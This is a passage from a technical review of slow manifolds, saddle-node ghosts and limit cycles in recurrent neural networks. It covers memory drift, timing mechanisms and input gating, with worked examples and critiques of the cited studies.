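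Suppose a small change of size ε alters the flow, so that x′ = f(x) + εp(x). Near the attractor, one can describe the state by its position y along the attractor and its distance z across it:

y′ = εg(y, z, ε)
z′ = h(y, z, ε)

With ε = 0, y does not change and z shrinks quickly. Neil Fenichel proved a theorem for the case where ε is small but not zero. If the flow is smooth, the attractor is bounded, and the attraction toward it is strong everywhere, then an attracting line, ring or surface of the same shape remains within a distance of order ε from the original, although most of the fixed points may disappear. States on this manifold stay on it, except perhaps at an edge, and drift along it at a speed of order ε.

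Ságodi and colleagues point out that this accounts for the weight-noise result in the averaging network. Random changes to the weights push the state in all 100 directions. In 98 of them, the fast attraction balances the push after a small shift, so the sheet stays nearly in place. Nothing opposes the push in the other two directions, so the state drifts along them.

The size of the drift limits the memory error. For states that start on the manifold M,

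average over M of |x(t) − x(0)| ≤ t × (largest speed on M)

The bound holds because no state can travel further than the largest speed multiplied by the time, so the average cannot either. The same multiplication converts a speed threshold into drift. The bound assumes a constant input and no noise, and it applies to distance in state space, so the output error also depends on the readout.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the largest speed on an attracting slow manifold is η, a change to the flow no bigger than η can cancel the drift and turn the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. This makes η a convenient measure of how far a network is from the ideal, but there may be no set of weights that produces the required change.

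### The two-unit line attractor worked through

The two-unit network from the first section is simple enough to show all of this in numbers. Its equations are

x₁′ = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊
x₂′ = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. As long as both brackets are positive, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ follow

s′ = 2 − 2s
d′ = 0

The sum settles at 1 and the difference stays where it is. The network can therefore store any number d between −1 and 1.

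Now add a small amount εᵢⱼ to the weight from unit j to unit i. The difference is no longer constant:

d′ = (ε₁₁ − ε₂₁)x₁ + (ε₁₂ − ε₂₂)x₂

The drift is A = ε₁₁ − ε₂₁ at the end of the segment where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and B = ε₁₂ − ε₂₂ at the opposite end. It changes steadily between these two values, so the signs of A and B determine the outcome.

| Drift at the ends | Fixed points that remain | Final value of d |
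|---|---|---|
| Outwards at both (A > 0, B < 0) | A saddle between two stable points | Near 1 or −1, depending on the start |
| Inwards at both (A < 0, B > 0) | One stable point between the ends | The same for every start |
| Same direction at both | One stable point at an end | The same for every start |

If the weight changes are random, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, there is a 1 in 4 chance of three fixed points and a 3 in 4 chance of one. These are the odds that Ságodi and colleagues give. (Their printed inequalities for the three-point case are the wrong way round, but their numerical example agrees with the table.)

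The drift is outward when ε₁₁ = ε₂₂ = 0.01 and ε₁₂ = ε₂₁ = −0.02. The equations become s′ = 2 − 2.01s and d′ = 0.03d. The sum settles at 0.995 instead of 1, so the segment barely moves, and the rate of attraction towards it is 67 times the rate of drift along it. The drift is inward when ε₁₁ = ε₂₂ = −0.02 and ε₁₂ = ε₂₁ = 0.01. The equation for s is the same as before, but d′ = −0.03d.

After 10 time units, a stored value of 0.5 has grown to 0.67 in the first network and shrunk to 0.37 in the second. The largest drift in d is about 0.03 in both, so the bound allows an average error of up to 0.3. The actual average error is about 0.13 in both networks, for stored values spread evenly from −1 to 1. After 67 time units the bound exceeds 2, the full length of the segment, and is no longer informative.

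The average errors also stay nearly equal at later times, and both approach 0.5. But the first network ends near 1 or −1, preserving one bit of information, the sign of the original number, while the second ends at 0 whatever the original number was. Neither the speed nor the average error distinguishes the two networks. Predicting what a network will remember long after a trial requires finding its fixed points and the states that lead to each.

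### Trained networks that store an angle

Ságodi and colleagues looked for the same division between short-term error and long-term behavior in trained networks. In one task, the network had to track a direction by adding up turning speeds over 256 steps. In the other, it had to remember a position on a circle during a delay of 50 to 400 steps. They trained ten networks of each design at each size (64, 128 or 256 units) and added noise to the state during training. The designs included LSTMs, GRUs and ordinary recurrent networks with different activation functions.

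To find the slow manifold, they ran each network for 16 times the length of a trial, kept the parts of each trajectory where the speed was below a thousandth of its maximum, and fitted a closed curve through them. They identified fixed points as the places on the curve where the direction of drift reversed.

The networks that learned the task well had a slow ring, or occasionally a slow torus, that matched the circle of angles. Most rings contained alternating stable points and saddles. After 256 steps of the direction-tracking task, the error was within the limit set by the largest speed. Much later, the error depended on the number of fixed points. Networks with similar errors at the end of a trial could have very different errors in the long run.

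On a ring with n evenly spaced stable points, every angle drifts to the nearest one, so the final error averages 90/n degrees, which is 45 degrees for two points and 15 degrees for six. If the ring has no fixed points, the state keeps going round it and the error can reach 180 degrees.

Changing the weights of hand-built models gave similar rings. In a six-neuron model of how a fly represents its heading, random weight changes replaced the continuous ring with 2 to 12 fixed points. The number depended on the pattern of the changes and stayed the same over a range of change sizes.

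The evidence from the trained networks is limited in scope. Ságodi and colleagues excluded networks with a normalized error above 1%, in which their method could not always identify a ring. Noise during training favours solutions that attract nearby states from the sides, and the linear readout rules out some ways of storing an angle. The results therefore show that noise-trained networks that perform well tend to have slow rings, but other solutions may exist under different conditions.

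A slow ring also makes a poor memory if it does not attract nearby states. Ságodi and colleagues built one network with a method that specifies fixed points and eigenvalues at a few places on a ring. Disturbances of 0.01 within the plane of the ring died away, but disturbances as small as 0.00001 out of the plane typically made the state leave the ring and not return.

### Making the ring flatter

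If drift limits short-term memory, a design that produces flatter rings should make memory more precise. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* tests one such design, based on a form of inhibition found in the brain. A second group of units tracks the network's activity, and the network divides each main unit's input by this group's activity. The divisor rises with the network's activity, which prevents runaway feedback while largely preserving the pattern of activity.

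On the position-memory task, the largest drift speed on the ring was between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so by the error bound the state can move at most 0.01 to 0.1 in 100 time units. On the direction-tracking task, about 90% of the trained networks formed a reliable ring, compared with under 50% of GRUs and LSTMs.

The paper describes the continuous manifolds in GRUs and LSTMs as "shattered" into separate stable points. Ságodi and colleagues also found rings of stable points and saddles in GRUs and LSTMs, but regard the rings as approximations to a continuous attractor. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same structure. Whether the fragmentation matters depends on how far the state drifts towards a stable point before the trial ends.

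The paper reports that saddles often outnumber stable fixed points in the divisive networks on the direction-tracking task. On a single attracting ring, saddles and stable points must alternate, so their numbers should be equal. The surplus of saddles suggests that the fixed-point search missed some stable points, labelled some as marginal (neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable), or included points that are not on the ring.

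Without input during the delay, networks with division and networks with subtraction both formed rings of mostly marginal points. When the networks had to follow a changing input, the subtractive version developed many more stable points. Division therefore seems to matter most when a network has to update its memory as well as hold it.

The divisive networks, which had the flatter ring, did worse over very long runs. Noise made their state wander along the ring, and the typical error of such a random walk grows as the square root of time. The stable points of the subtractive networks held the state in place. Stable points cause an immediate rounding error, but then correct small disturbances. The better choice depends on how long the memory has to last and how noisy the network is.

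### Two meanings of "ghost"

The slow manifold that Ságodi and colleagues call a "ghost" differs from the ghost that a saddle-node bifurcation leaves, and confusing the two leads to wrong predictions.

In the two-unit network, the whole segment is a ghost in their sense. Its interior contains no saddle-node ghost, because the drift changes linearly along the segment and so cannot have a non-zero minimum between the ends. Small weight changes cause slow movement all along the segment, so the travel time follows D/s, not π/√r.

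A slow manifold and a saddle-node ghost can occur together on a ring. Suppose a stored angle drifts at the rate θ′ = ω + k sin θ, with ω and k both small and positive. When k is greater than ω, the ring has one stable point and one saddle. They merge when k equals ω. When k is slightly less than ω, the angle goes all the way round but slows down near the place where they merged. The entire ring is then a slow manifold, and the region where the angle slows down is the ghost.

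The paper on divisive normalization uses the term even more loosely, for saddles that let the state move smoothly along a ring. It also calls them "slow channels", which is less misleading because a saddle is an actual fixed point.

### Recall without a stable memory

Slow points can also hold a memory after all the stable states have disappeared. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (Clark, 2026) studied this in Hopfield networks and their extensions. A Hopfield network stores patterns by strengthening connections between units that are active together. Given a damaged version of a pattern, it should move to a stable state close to the original. A formula sets the weights, so the network needs no trial-and-error training.

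Such a network can hold only a limited number of patterns, about 0.13 per unit in the version Clark studied. Above this limit the stable memories vanish abruptly, which researchers call the "blackout catastrophe". Clark simulated a network of 20,000 units with 4,000 patterns, well above its limit of about 2,600, and the results closely matched a theory for infinitely large networks.

The overloaded network could still recall patterns temporarily. When it started from a partial match, its state quickly became more similar to the stored pattern and then slowly drifted away. The closest match it reached could be very good, and the quality of this match declined smoothly as the number of patterns increased, with no sudden drop at the limit. Networks below the limit behaved the same way when they started too far from a pattern to settle on it.

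Clark attributes this to slow regions that remain near the patterns after the stable states have gone. These networks have an energy, ε, which always decreases:

dε/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ φ′(xᵢ)(xᵢ′)²

The right-hand side is a weighted version of squared speed, so it is closely related to q. The energy fell rapidly while the match improved and slowly while it faded, as expected if the state was crossing a slow region. But the weights φ′(xᵢ) are small for units near their maximum or minimum activity, so those units can still be moving somewhat while the energy falls slowly.

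The slow regions may be saddle-node ghosts, since stable states disappeared from the same places when the number of patterns increased. Clark did not apply the tests that would confirm this, such as looking for an eigenvalue that changes sign or reducing the load until a pair of fixed points appears. It is also unclear how the recall ends. The match to the pattern seemed to level off above zero, but Clark could not follow it further because the amount of computation grows with the square of the time covered.

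Extensions of the Hopfield network in which groups of three or five units interact also showed temporary recall. With groups of five, recall improved much only when the state started close to the pattern, while in the ordinary Hopfield network it improved even when the initial match was modest.

A network that relies on temporary recall has to read the memory at the right time. Above the limit, the best time to read was latest for states that started with an intermediate match to the pattern. Waiting did little to improve the match for states that started very close to the pattern, and states that started far away never came close. An analyst can calculate the best time from the simulation, but a brain or a downstream network would need another way to determine when to read.

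Clark notes one possible solution from other researchers' work, which is to let connections change quickly while the network runs. The state's brief visit to a pattern could then strengthen that pattern and turn the slow region into a stable memory.

### When a continuous attractor is the right idealization

Ságodi and colleagues argue that the continuous attractor remains the right model for memories of continuous values, even though no real network has an exact one. They give four conditions for a network to be close to the ideal:

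- its states correspond smoothly and one-to-one to the stored values;
- the stored value drifts slowly;
- the memory survives small disturbances to the state;
- the memory survives small changes to the weights.

The averaging network and the angle-storing networks fit this description well. The ideal model correctly predicts the shape of the manifold and the number of slow directions, and the largest speed gives an estimate of the error from ignoring the drift.

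Clark instead argues for methods that describe memory without reference to fixed points. Overloaded Hopfield networks are strong evidence for this, because a description based on stable states predicts that recall should fail, yet these networks still recall patterns for a time. Their movement towards a pattern is part of the recall, so treating all movement as an error would miss how the memory works.

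These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different uses of movement. If the state should ideally stay still after the input, a continuous attractor (or a set of stable points, for separate classes) is a good first description, and drift is a correction to it. If the state has to move to improve the answer, the analyst needs to describe the whole path. In both cases, the analyst still needs to look beyond the trial, because two networks with the same drift can have different fixed points.

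An analyst can choose between the descriptions by measuring accuracy at many delays, including some far longer than the training trials. A steady decline suggests drift or noise, and a plateau suggests that some stable points remain. If accuracy rises before it falls, the network is using temporary recall, and an analyst who tests it only at the end would conclude that it never retrieved the memory.

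## Reading timing from a bottleneck

Slow drift causes errors in memory tasks, but in timing tasks it can time the response. The network's state crosses a bottleneck during the delay, and the network responds when the state comes out. A network can also produce a delay without a bottleneck, so an analyst who finds a slow region during a delay still has to show that it determines how long the delay lasts.

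### The delayed-activation task

The simplest timing task has no input. In the delayed-activation task, the network starts from a given state, keeps its output at 0 until time T and then switches it to 1. Dinc and colleagues solved this task with the equation x′ = r + x², starting the state at x = 0 and setting the output to 1 once x exceeds a threshold. Setting the half-passage time, π/(2√r), equal to T gives

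r = π²/(4T²)

For T = 100, r is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and √r is about 0.0157. The position follows from x(t) = √r tan(√r t):

| Time | x | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00025 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99.9 | 10 | 100 |

The output switches abruptly because the x² term dominates once x is well above √r. From then on, x is close to 1/(T − t), so it grows from 0.1 to 1 in 9 time units and from 1 to 10 in only 0.9. The switch is still abrupt with a smooth readout. For their rank-one network, Dinc and colleagues used an output of σ(10(x − 1)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For the solution above, this output rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in about 0.2 time units, after a wait of 99.

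### The same delay from a limit cycle

Kurtkaya and colleagues analysed another solution to the task, an idealized limit cycle in which the state moves round a circle at constant speed. Its horizontal position is x(t) = sin(2πrt), and the output is 1 whenever x is negative. The output therefore switches on after half a turn, which takes 1/(2r). For this to match the delay T, r must be 1/(2T), or 0.005 for T = 100. The output would return to 0 after another half turn, but the trial ends first if the response period is no longer than the delay.

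Training rank-two networks produced both solutions, which differ only after the trial. With a delay of 75 milliseconds, a network failed to learn at a learning rate of 1, formed a limit cycle at 0.01 and used slow points at 0.0001.

A network can also change its mechanism during training. After 40,000 epochs, one network trained with a delay of 150 milliseconds and a learning rate of 0.01 had a line of slow points leading to a stable fixed point. By epoch 67,000 the line had begun to curve, and by epoch 130,000 the network had a limit cycle. An analysis of a partly trained network may therefore not apply to the finished one.

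A small change to the task also affected the solution. In a study of 1,600 rank-two networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues compared the original task with a version in which the output had to return to 0 for 30 milliseconds after the response. Limit cycles became more common as the delay grew, and adding this period made them far more common.

A likely reason is that the state now has to cross the readout's boundary twice, which a closed loop does naturally. But the state could also leave a ghost, cross the boundary, cross back and stop at a stable fixed point where the output is 0. The task therefore does not require limit cycles, and the preference for them reflects which solutions training reaches easily.

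### Eighty thousand networks

Kurtkaya and colleagues then tested full-rank networks of 100 units on a delayed cue-discrimination task. One of two cues appears for 30 milliseconds, and after a delay the network has to turn on the matching output for 50 milliseconds. The network must therefore store which cue appeared and also time its response.

The main experiments varied the delay from 0 to 400 milliseconds and the learning rate from 0.001 to about 0.3, with 100 random seeds for each combination. Another 6,300 networks had to return their outputs to 0 for 50 milliseconds after the response. Networks with lower learning rates trained for longer. The loss gave extra weight to the response period, because otherwise a network could achieve a low loss by always outputting 0. Including the control experiments and the rank-two networks, there were about 80,000 networks in total.

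At short delays, most successful networks used slow points. Longer delays favoured limit cycles, and beyond a certain delay no network learned the task. Both boundaries moved to shorter delays as the learning rate rose. Kurtkaya and colleagues fitted each with a power law, in which the highest workable learning rate falls as T^(−β):

| Experiment | Boundary | β | Cut in learning rate when the time doubles |
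|---|---|---|---|
| No post-response period | Longest delay that networks learn | 2.72 ± 0.07 | 6.6-fold |
| No post-response period | Longest delay with slow points | 4.05 ± 0.10 | 17-fold |
| 50 ms post-response period | Longest delay that networks learn | 2.65 ± 0.23 | 6.3-fold |
| No delay, response of varying length | Longest response that networks learn | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 1.3-fold |

Slow-point solutions disappeared with the post-response period. The last row is a control in which networks had to sustain an output for longer. They had little trouble doing so, so the steep scaling laws come from having to wait, not from the length of the trial. Doubling the units' time constant to 20 milliseconds left the scaling laws unchanged.

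The one-variable models predict β between 4 and 5 for slow points and between 2 and 3 for limit cycles. The lower value in each range applies when the delay and the response are equally long, and the higher one when the delay is much longer. In both models, training fails when an update makes the delay so long that the response falls after the end of the trial. The loss is then flat, so it provides no gradient to undo the update.

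This is more likely for a ghost for two reasons. First, a small change in r near the solution changes the delay by 2T³/π² times that amount for the ghost, compared with 2T² times for the cycle. For T = 100, changing r by 0.00001 shifts the ghost's delay by 2 time units and the cycle's by 0.2. Second, the flat region is closer to the solution for the ghost. With equal delay and response periods, it begins 0.00019 below the correct r for the ghost and 0.0025 below it for the cycle.

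The formulas for long delays also predict where limit cycles should take over. The highest learning rates are (π⁴/4)·T_resp·T⁻⁵ for the ghost and (1/4)·T_resp·T⁻³ for the cycle, where T_resp is the length of the response. They are equal at T = π², or about 9.9 time constants, which is 99 milliseconds when the time constant is 10 milliseconds. Above about 100 milliseconds, slow-point solutions in the full-rank networks did become rarer than their power law predicts. The agreement may be a coincidence, because a learning rate does not mean the same thing in a model with one parameter and a network with 10,000 recurrent weights. Networks with a time constant of 20 milliseconds could be used to test this, since their crossover should come at about 200 milliseconds.

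The exponents are less certain than their error bars suggest. In the first version of the paper, Kurtkaya and colleagues reported more than 35,000 networks and estimated the boundaries with a different fit. They found exponents of 2.40 without the post-response period and 1.57 with it. The estimate of 1.57 was outside the predicted range and has since changed by 1.08, several times the published error of 0.23. The fits also cover only about a tenfold range of delays. The finding that slow points need much lower learning rates than limit cycles is more secure than the value of any exponent.

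### A limit cycle can contain a ghost

To sort the networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues ran each one for nine trial lengths beyond the end of the trial. They reduced its activity to two principal components, measured how similar the states at different times were, and calculated what share of the variation in this similarity was at low frequencies. They labelled the mechanism a "ghost point" if the share was at least half, and a limit cycle otherwise.

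This procedure detects repeated activity but does not test for a ghost, so it would give the same label to a network that passes a saddle or drifts along a slow manifold before settling. The exponent of 4.05 agrees with the ghost model, which is indirect evidence that many of these networks used ghosts. The eigenvalue and continuation tests described earlier could confirm this.

The limit-cycle label has the opposite problem, because a limit cycle can depend on a ghost for its timing. The equation θ′ = ω + k sin θ, used earlier for a drifting angle, has a limit cycle whenever k is below ω. One full turn takes

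2π/√(ω² − k²)

With ω = 1, a turn takes 6.3 time units when k = 0 and 44.5 when k = 0.99. Nearly all the extra time comes from the bottleneck, where the speed falls to 0.01. A network with this bottleneck would repeat its activity after the trial, but its delay would follow the same square-root law as a ghost's. Kurtkaya and colleagues' idealized cycle has k = 0, so it has no bottleneck.

A trained network can have both slow points and a limit cycle. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), activity slowed during the delay as the state passed a series of slow points, but it eventually converged to a limit cycle. The only true fixed points were at the centre of the cycle. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) classifies networks by whether the state finally reaches a fixed point or a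 limit cycle, and by whether the delay itself takes place at a fixed point. For timing, it would also help to classify them by whether the state moves evenly or spends most of the delay in one place.

### Timing by controlled speed

Work on how animals time their movements mostly supports a different mechanism, in which the state follows much the same path for every interval and an input controls how fast it moves. Wang, Narain and colleagues (2017), in *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*, recorded from the medial frontal cortex of monkeys trained to produce different time intervals. Individual neurons had complex activity patterns that stretched or shrank to match the interval. Trained recurrent networks did the same, and the strength of an external input determined the amount of stretching.

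*Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* describes the design of these networks. A brief pulse starts the interval, a steady "speed" input continues throughout it, and the network responds when its activity reaches a particular pattern.

Wang and colleagues attribute the scaling to the network's nonlinearity. A single tanh unit that excites itself with a weight of 1 shows how a steady input can change the speed of the dynamics. A small displacement of the unit's activity decays at a rate of 1 − φ′, where φ′ is the slope of tanh at its current activation. At an activation of 0.23, the slope is about 0.95 and the rate is 0.05. An input that raises the activation to 0.33 lowers the slope to about 0.90, which doubles the rate to 0.10 without changing any weights.

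The stretching is evidence against a single ghost setting the delay. Changing r alters how long the state stays near the ghost but has almost no effect on how long it takes to leave. Going from x = 0.1 to the response takes 9.9 time units when the delay is 100 and 10.0 when it is 200. If an input had halved the speed everywhere, this last part would have taken 19.8. An analyst can make the same comparison in any network that produces several delays by aligning the activity to the response and checking whether the final rise stretches with the delay.

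*Flexible Sensorimotor Computations through Rapid Reconfiguration of Cortical Dynamics* (Remington, Narain and colleagues, 2018) found that inputs and initial conditions together controlled the timing of monkeys' movements by setting the speed at which activity evolved while the animal produced the interval. Recurrent network models supported this account. An initial condition can also change the delay at a ghost. A state that starts at −√r instead of 0 takes one and a half times as long to leave, but its speed at any given point is the same. Comparing speeds at matching states can therefore distinguish a start farther back from slower movement along the path.

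Some networks control how fast the state moves along a slow manifold. *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics* constructs a network with an attracting ring along which the state drifts. A steady input pushes the ring perpendicular to its plane and decay pulls it back, so the ring sits where the two balance. The drift is faster when the input is stronger. The travel time is D/s, as for any slow manifold, and the input sets s.

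In 2023, Beiran and colleagues trained a low-rank network for flexible timing. *Dynamic control of sequential retrieval speed in networks with heterogeneous learning rules* describes this approach as using backpropagation to shape the network's dynamics and a one-dimensional input to control them. Its own model instead replays stored sequences at a speed set by the strength of an external input. The network has to learn which strength gives which speed, but can then apply the same mapping to other stored sequences. Each ghost has its own r, so a setting learned for one ghost would not generally work for another.

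An older idea is climbing activity, in which a neuron's firing rate rises steadily and triggers a response at a fixed level. In a model Durstewitz proposed in 2003, positive feedback inside each neuron nearly balances the decay of its activity, so the rate drifts at a controllable speed. This is close to a slow manifold. The review *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* contrasts such ramps with codes in which each neuron follows its own curve or neurons fire in sequence. With a ghost, x covers only 1.6% of the distance to a threshold of 1 in the first half of a delay of 100, so it produces neither a steady ramp nor an evenly spaced sequence.

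Variability can also be compared with that of networks that need no ghost because they tell time by their position on a learned path. In *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves*, Hardy, Goudar and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks of this kind to produce the same pattern at different speeds. The networks followed Weber's law, in which the standard deviation of a timed response grows in proportion to its average length. They also predicted that people would be more precise when producing a pattern faster, and experiments confirmed this.

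At a ghost with a fixed amount of noise, the earlier noise formula implies that the standard deviation of the delay T grows as T^(5/2). With g = 0.0001, it is about 2.5 time units for a delay of 100 and 14 for a delay of 200. On a path of fixed length travelled at constant speed, the standard deviation grows as T^(3/2). Both grow faster than Weber's law predicts, but the ghost's timing is much less precise at long delays. The test works best in an artificial network where the analyst controls the noise. If r varied from trial to trial in proportion to its size, a ghost would follow Weber's law too.

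### Three tests for a trained network

The analyst can separate these mechanisms by running the network past the end of the trial, varying a control input and nudging the state.

| Mechanism | After the trial | Delay as a control input changes | Small forward nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost on an open path | Settles elsewhere | 1/T² follows a straight line | Large effect early, small effect late |
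| Ghost on a limit cycle | Repeats, with long pauses | 1/T² follows a straight line | Large effect early, small effect late |
| Limit cycle at constant speed | Repeats evenly | 1/T follows a straight line | Same effect at any time |
| Open path at controlled speed | Depends on where the path ends | 1/T follows a straight line | Same effect at any time |
| Stable fixed point with a separate trigger | Stays at rest or moves when triggered | Depends on the trigger | Decays |

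Running the network past the end of the trial can show whether it settles at a stable fixed point or follows a cycle. It should run without noise and with the same input it received during the delay. Running it for nine extra trial lengths, as Kurtkaya and colleagues did, will reveal most cycles, but a cycle with a longer period could look like a fixed point. The speed distinguishes the two, because it falls to zero at a stable fixed point and stays above zero on a cycle. Plotting the speed along the whole path also shows whether a cycle contains a bottleneck.

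**Varying a control input.** Near a ghost's bifurcation, r changes almost linearly with a constant input p, so plotting 1/T² against p gives a straight line. The line reaches zero at the input where a pair of fixed points appears. If p controls speed directly, plotting 1/T against p gives a straight line instead. Suppose the delay is 100 when p is 0.4 above the value at which movement stops. Reducing this distance to 0.1 lengthens the delay to 200 at a ghost, but to 400 if p controls speed directly.

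The delays need to span a wide range. If they run only from 100 to 200, straight lines in 1/T and 1/T² through the same end points predict delays that differ by at most about 6%. For a tenfold range, the difference reaches 74%. The starting state also has to stay in the same position relative to the slowest point, because a change in the input can move that point, and this shift can itself alter the delay.

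**Nudging the state.** A forward nudge at a ghost saves the time the state would have needed to cover that distance. In the delayed-activation solution with T = 100, starting at x = 0.005 instead of 0 gives a delay of

T = (1/√r)[π/2 − arctan(0.005/√r)] ≈ 80

The nudge is 0.5% of the distance to a threshold of 1, but it shortens the delay by a fifth. Later nudges change the delay less because the state is already moving faster. The next table compares the ghost with a path of length 1 that the state crosses at constant speed in 100 time units.

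| Time of the 0.005 nudge | Delay at the ghost | Delay on the constant-speed path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 99.5 |
| 50 | 91 | 99.5 |
| 90 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Near a stable fixed point, the nudge would decay. With r = −2.5 × 10⁻⁴, the stable point is at −0.0157, and only about 5% of a displacement of 0.005 remains after 100 time units. However, a nudge larger than 0.031 toward the unstable fixed point would push the state past that point, and the state would escape.

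Nudging the state backwards helps distinguish a ghost from a saddle. At the ghost, starting at −0.005 lengthens the delay to about 120, and even a very large backward nudge can at most double the original delay, to the full passage time. At a saddle, a backward nudge larger than the state's displacement from the balancing line sends the state away in the opposite direction, and the response may never occur.

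In a full network, the analyst applies the nudge along the slow direction ṽ from the passage-time derivation. If the nudge moves the state forward by δ along the flow at the slowest point, where the speed is γ, the response should come about δ/γ earlier. This estimate holds when δ is well below the bottleneck's half-width, √(γ/β). As a control, the analyst applies a nudge of the same size at right angles to the flow. At a ghost, this nudge should decay and leave the response time almost unchanged.

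## Reading gating and decisions from ghosts

In the timing networks, the state leaves the bottleneck on its own. Many other tasks require a network to withhold its response until a signal arrives, or to choose between several responses. A saddle-node bifurcation suits both kinds of task because a small change in input can turn a point where the state rests into one it only passes through.

### A constant input as a gate

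Suppose an input p raises r in the one-variable equation from a resting value of −0.01:

x′ = p − 0.01 + x²

Without input, there is a stable point at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. The state rests at −0.1 and the network does not respond. The stable point lasts until p reaches 0.01. Above that value, the state crosses the ghost and the response follows. Starting from −0.1, this takes

T = (1/√r)[π/2 + arctan(0.1/√r)], with r = p − 0.01

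The response time therefore falls roughly as one over the square root of the excess input, r.

| Input p | Excess r | Response time | Shortest input that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | none | never | none |
| 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 304 | 294 |
| 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 54 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 10 | 4.6 |

For small excesses, T is close to π/√r, the full passage time. For large excesses, it approaches π/(2√r), because the bottleneck becomes so wide that the state starts near its middle.

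The last column matters when the input is temporary. If the input ends while x is still below 0.1, the fixed points return and the state slides back to −0.1. The gate thus blocks inputs that are too weak, however long they last, and inputs that are too short.

Noise alone can open the gate. The earlier escape formula gives a mean wait of about 25,000 time units at a noise strength of 0.02, but only about 600 at 0.03. A lower resting value of r would prevent these premature responses but require a stronger input.

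The theta neuron, a simplified spiking cell that Koch and Nandan use as an example, contains the same gate. Its phase θ follows

θ′ = 1 − cos θ + (1 + cos θ)η

and substituting x = tan(θ/2) turns this into x′ = η + x². The neuron is silent when η is below 0 and fires every π/√η time units when η is above 0. Since the phase runs round a circle, the neuron returns to the gate after each spike. A network that should respond only once needs somewhere else for the state to go.

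Two gates that influence each other are harder to analyse. *Local interaction of two systems with saddle-node bifurcations* (2026) follows 22,500 starting states for each setting of such a pair. At some settings every trajectory eventually gets through, and at others none does. At the remaining settings the outcome depends on the starting state, so one trajectory that gets through is weak evidence that a gate is open. Ghosts appear near the boundaries between these three cases.

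### A pulse that moves the state

A brief, strong input can produce a response without keeping the gate open. It pushes the state to a new place, and the flow without input then carries the state to the response.

With r still at −0.01, a pulse has to carry the state from −0.1 past the unstable point at 0.1, a distance of 0.2. If it moves the state by 0.19, the state falls back. If it moves the state to some x above 0.1, the passage formula that Koch and colleagues give for negative r yields a remaining time of

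T = 5 ln[(x + 0.1)/(x − 0.1)]

A push of 0.21 gives a response after 15 time units, and a push of 0.3 after 5.5.

A pulse can also make a state leave a ghost sooner. With r = 0.0001, a state at x = 0 takes 157 time units to leave without a pulse. A pulse that shifts x by 0.05 cuts this to 20, and one that shifts x by 0.1 cuts it to 10.

| Mechanism | If the signal never comes | Response time as the signal gets stronger |
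|---|---|---|
| Constant input removes the stable point | No response | Falls as 1/√(excess input) |
| Pulse carries the state past the unstable point | No response | Falls with the logarithm of the overshoot |
| Pulse pushes the state out of a ghost | A late response | Falls roughly as 1/(size of the push) |

The simplest test is to withhold the signal and run the network for much longer than a trial. Varying the signal's strength and duration can separate a gate from a push. The effect of a push depends on strength multiplied by duration, while a gating signal must exceed a minimum strength, however long it lasts.

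One system can show both behaviours. In the gate example, an input of 0.05 has to last 4.6 time units, so the product of its strength and duration is 0.23, close to the 0.2 that an instantaneous push needs. For an input of 0.0101, the product has to be about 3. The labels describe how an input acts in a particular trial, and the same network may respond differently to a long weak signal and a short strong one.

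### Learning to choose and to wait

According to Kurtkaya and colleagues, a ghost in the delayed-activation task has to store only the duration of the delay. Dinc and colleagues also trained networks on two tasks that involve a choice. In delayed cue discrimination, described earlier, the network has to repeat a cue, which here is +1 or −1. In delayed match-to-sample, a second cue follows the delay, and the network has to output 1 if the cues agree and 0 if they differ. Rank-one networks did not learn accurate solutions, so the simplest examples have rank two. All the networks had 100 units with a time constant of 10 milliseconds.

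**Cue discrimination.** The rank-two network received a cue for 10 milliseconds, followed by a 50-millisecond delay. Its error fell sharply twice during the first 8,000 epochs of training. At the first drop, a bifurcation gave the network two attractors, one for each response, so it could distinguish the cues, but it responded too early. At the second, two ghosts formed, one on the path for each cue, and delayed the responses. Further training adjusted the speed near the ghosts and stretched them into longer slow regions until the responses came at the right time.

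The only input in this task is the cue, which ends before the delay begins, so no later signal opens a gate. The cue selects a path, and the ghost on that path sets the waiting time. The wait lasts only five time constants, so the passage-time formula gives a γβ of about 0.1 if the state starts at the slowest point and 0.4 if it makes the full passage. Both values describe a wide, mild bottleneck, and a network could also produce such a short wait without a ghost.

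The full-rank network also acquired two fixed points for the answers first and a ghost later, but it used the ghost for only one cue. For the other cue, the state took a curved path that delayed the response. Looking only for slow points would therefore have explained only half of the trials. A direct test of the ghost's role would be to add a small constant input along the flow at the ghost. If this reading is right, the input should shift the response time much more for the cue for which the network uses the ghost than for the other.

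In the match-to-sample task, the rank-two network received each cue for 30 milliseconds, with an 80-millisecond delay between them. Early in training, it formed several short-lived ghosts and gave the same delayed response whatever the cues were. It could compare the cues only later, when its flow contained several cycles with ghosts on and around them. The state then lingered near a ghost until the second cue either pushed it onto a larger cycle, which produced an output of 1, or left it on a smaller one, which produced 0.

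The full-rank network, with a delay of 150 milliseconds, also began with a ghost that delayed every response. It later developed fixed points that, together with the ghost, held the state until the second cue.

Dinc and colleagues' account suggests that the second cue acts as a pulse, but the evidence does not settle this, because they mapped the flow and searched for slow points with the inputs set to zero. A 30-millisecond cue lasts three time constants, long enough for the state to move some way through the flow that exists only while the cue is on. That flow might have no slow region where the ghost was, in which case the cue would also open a gate. Repeating the search with each cue held on would show whether it does.

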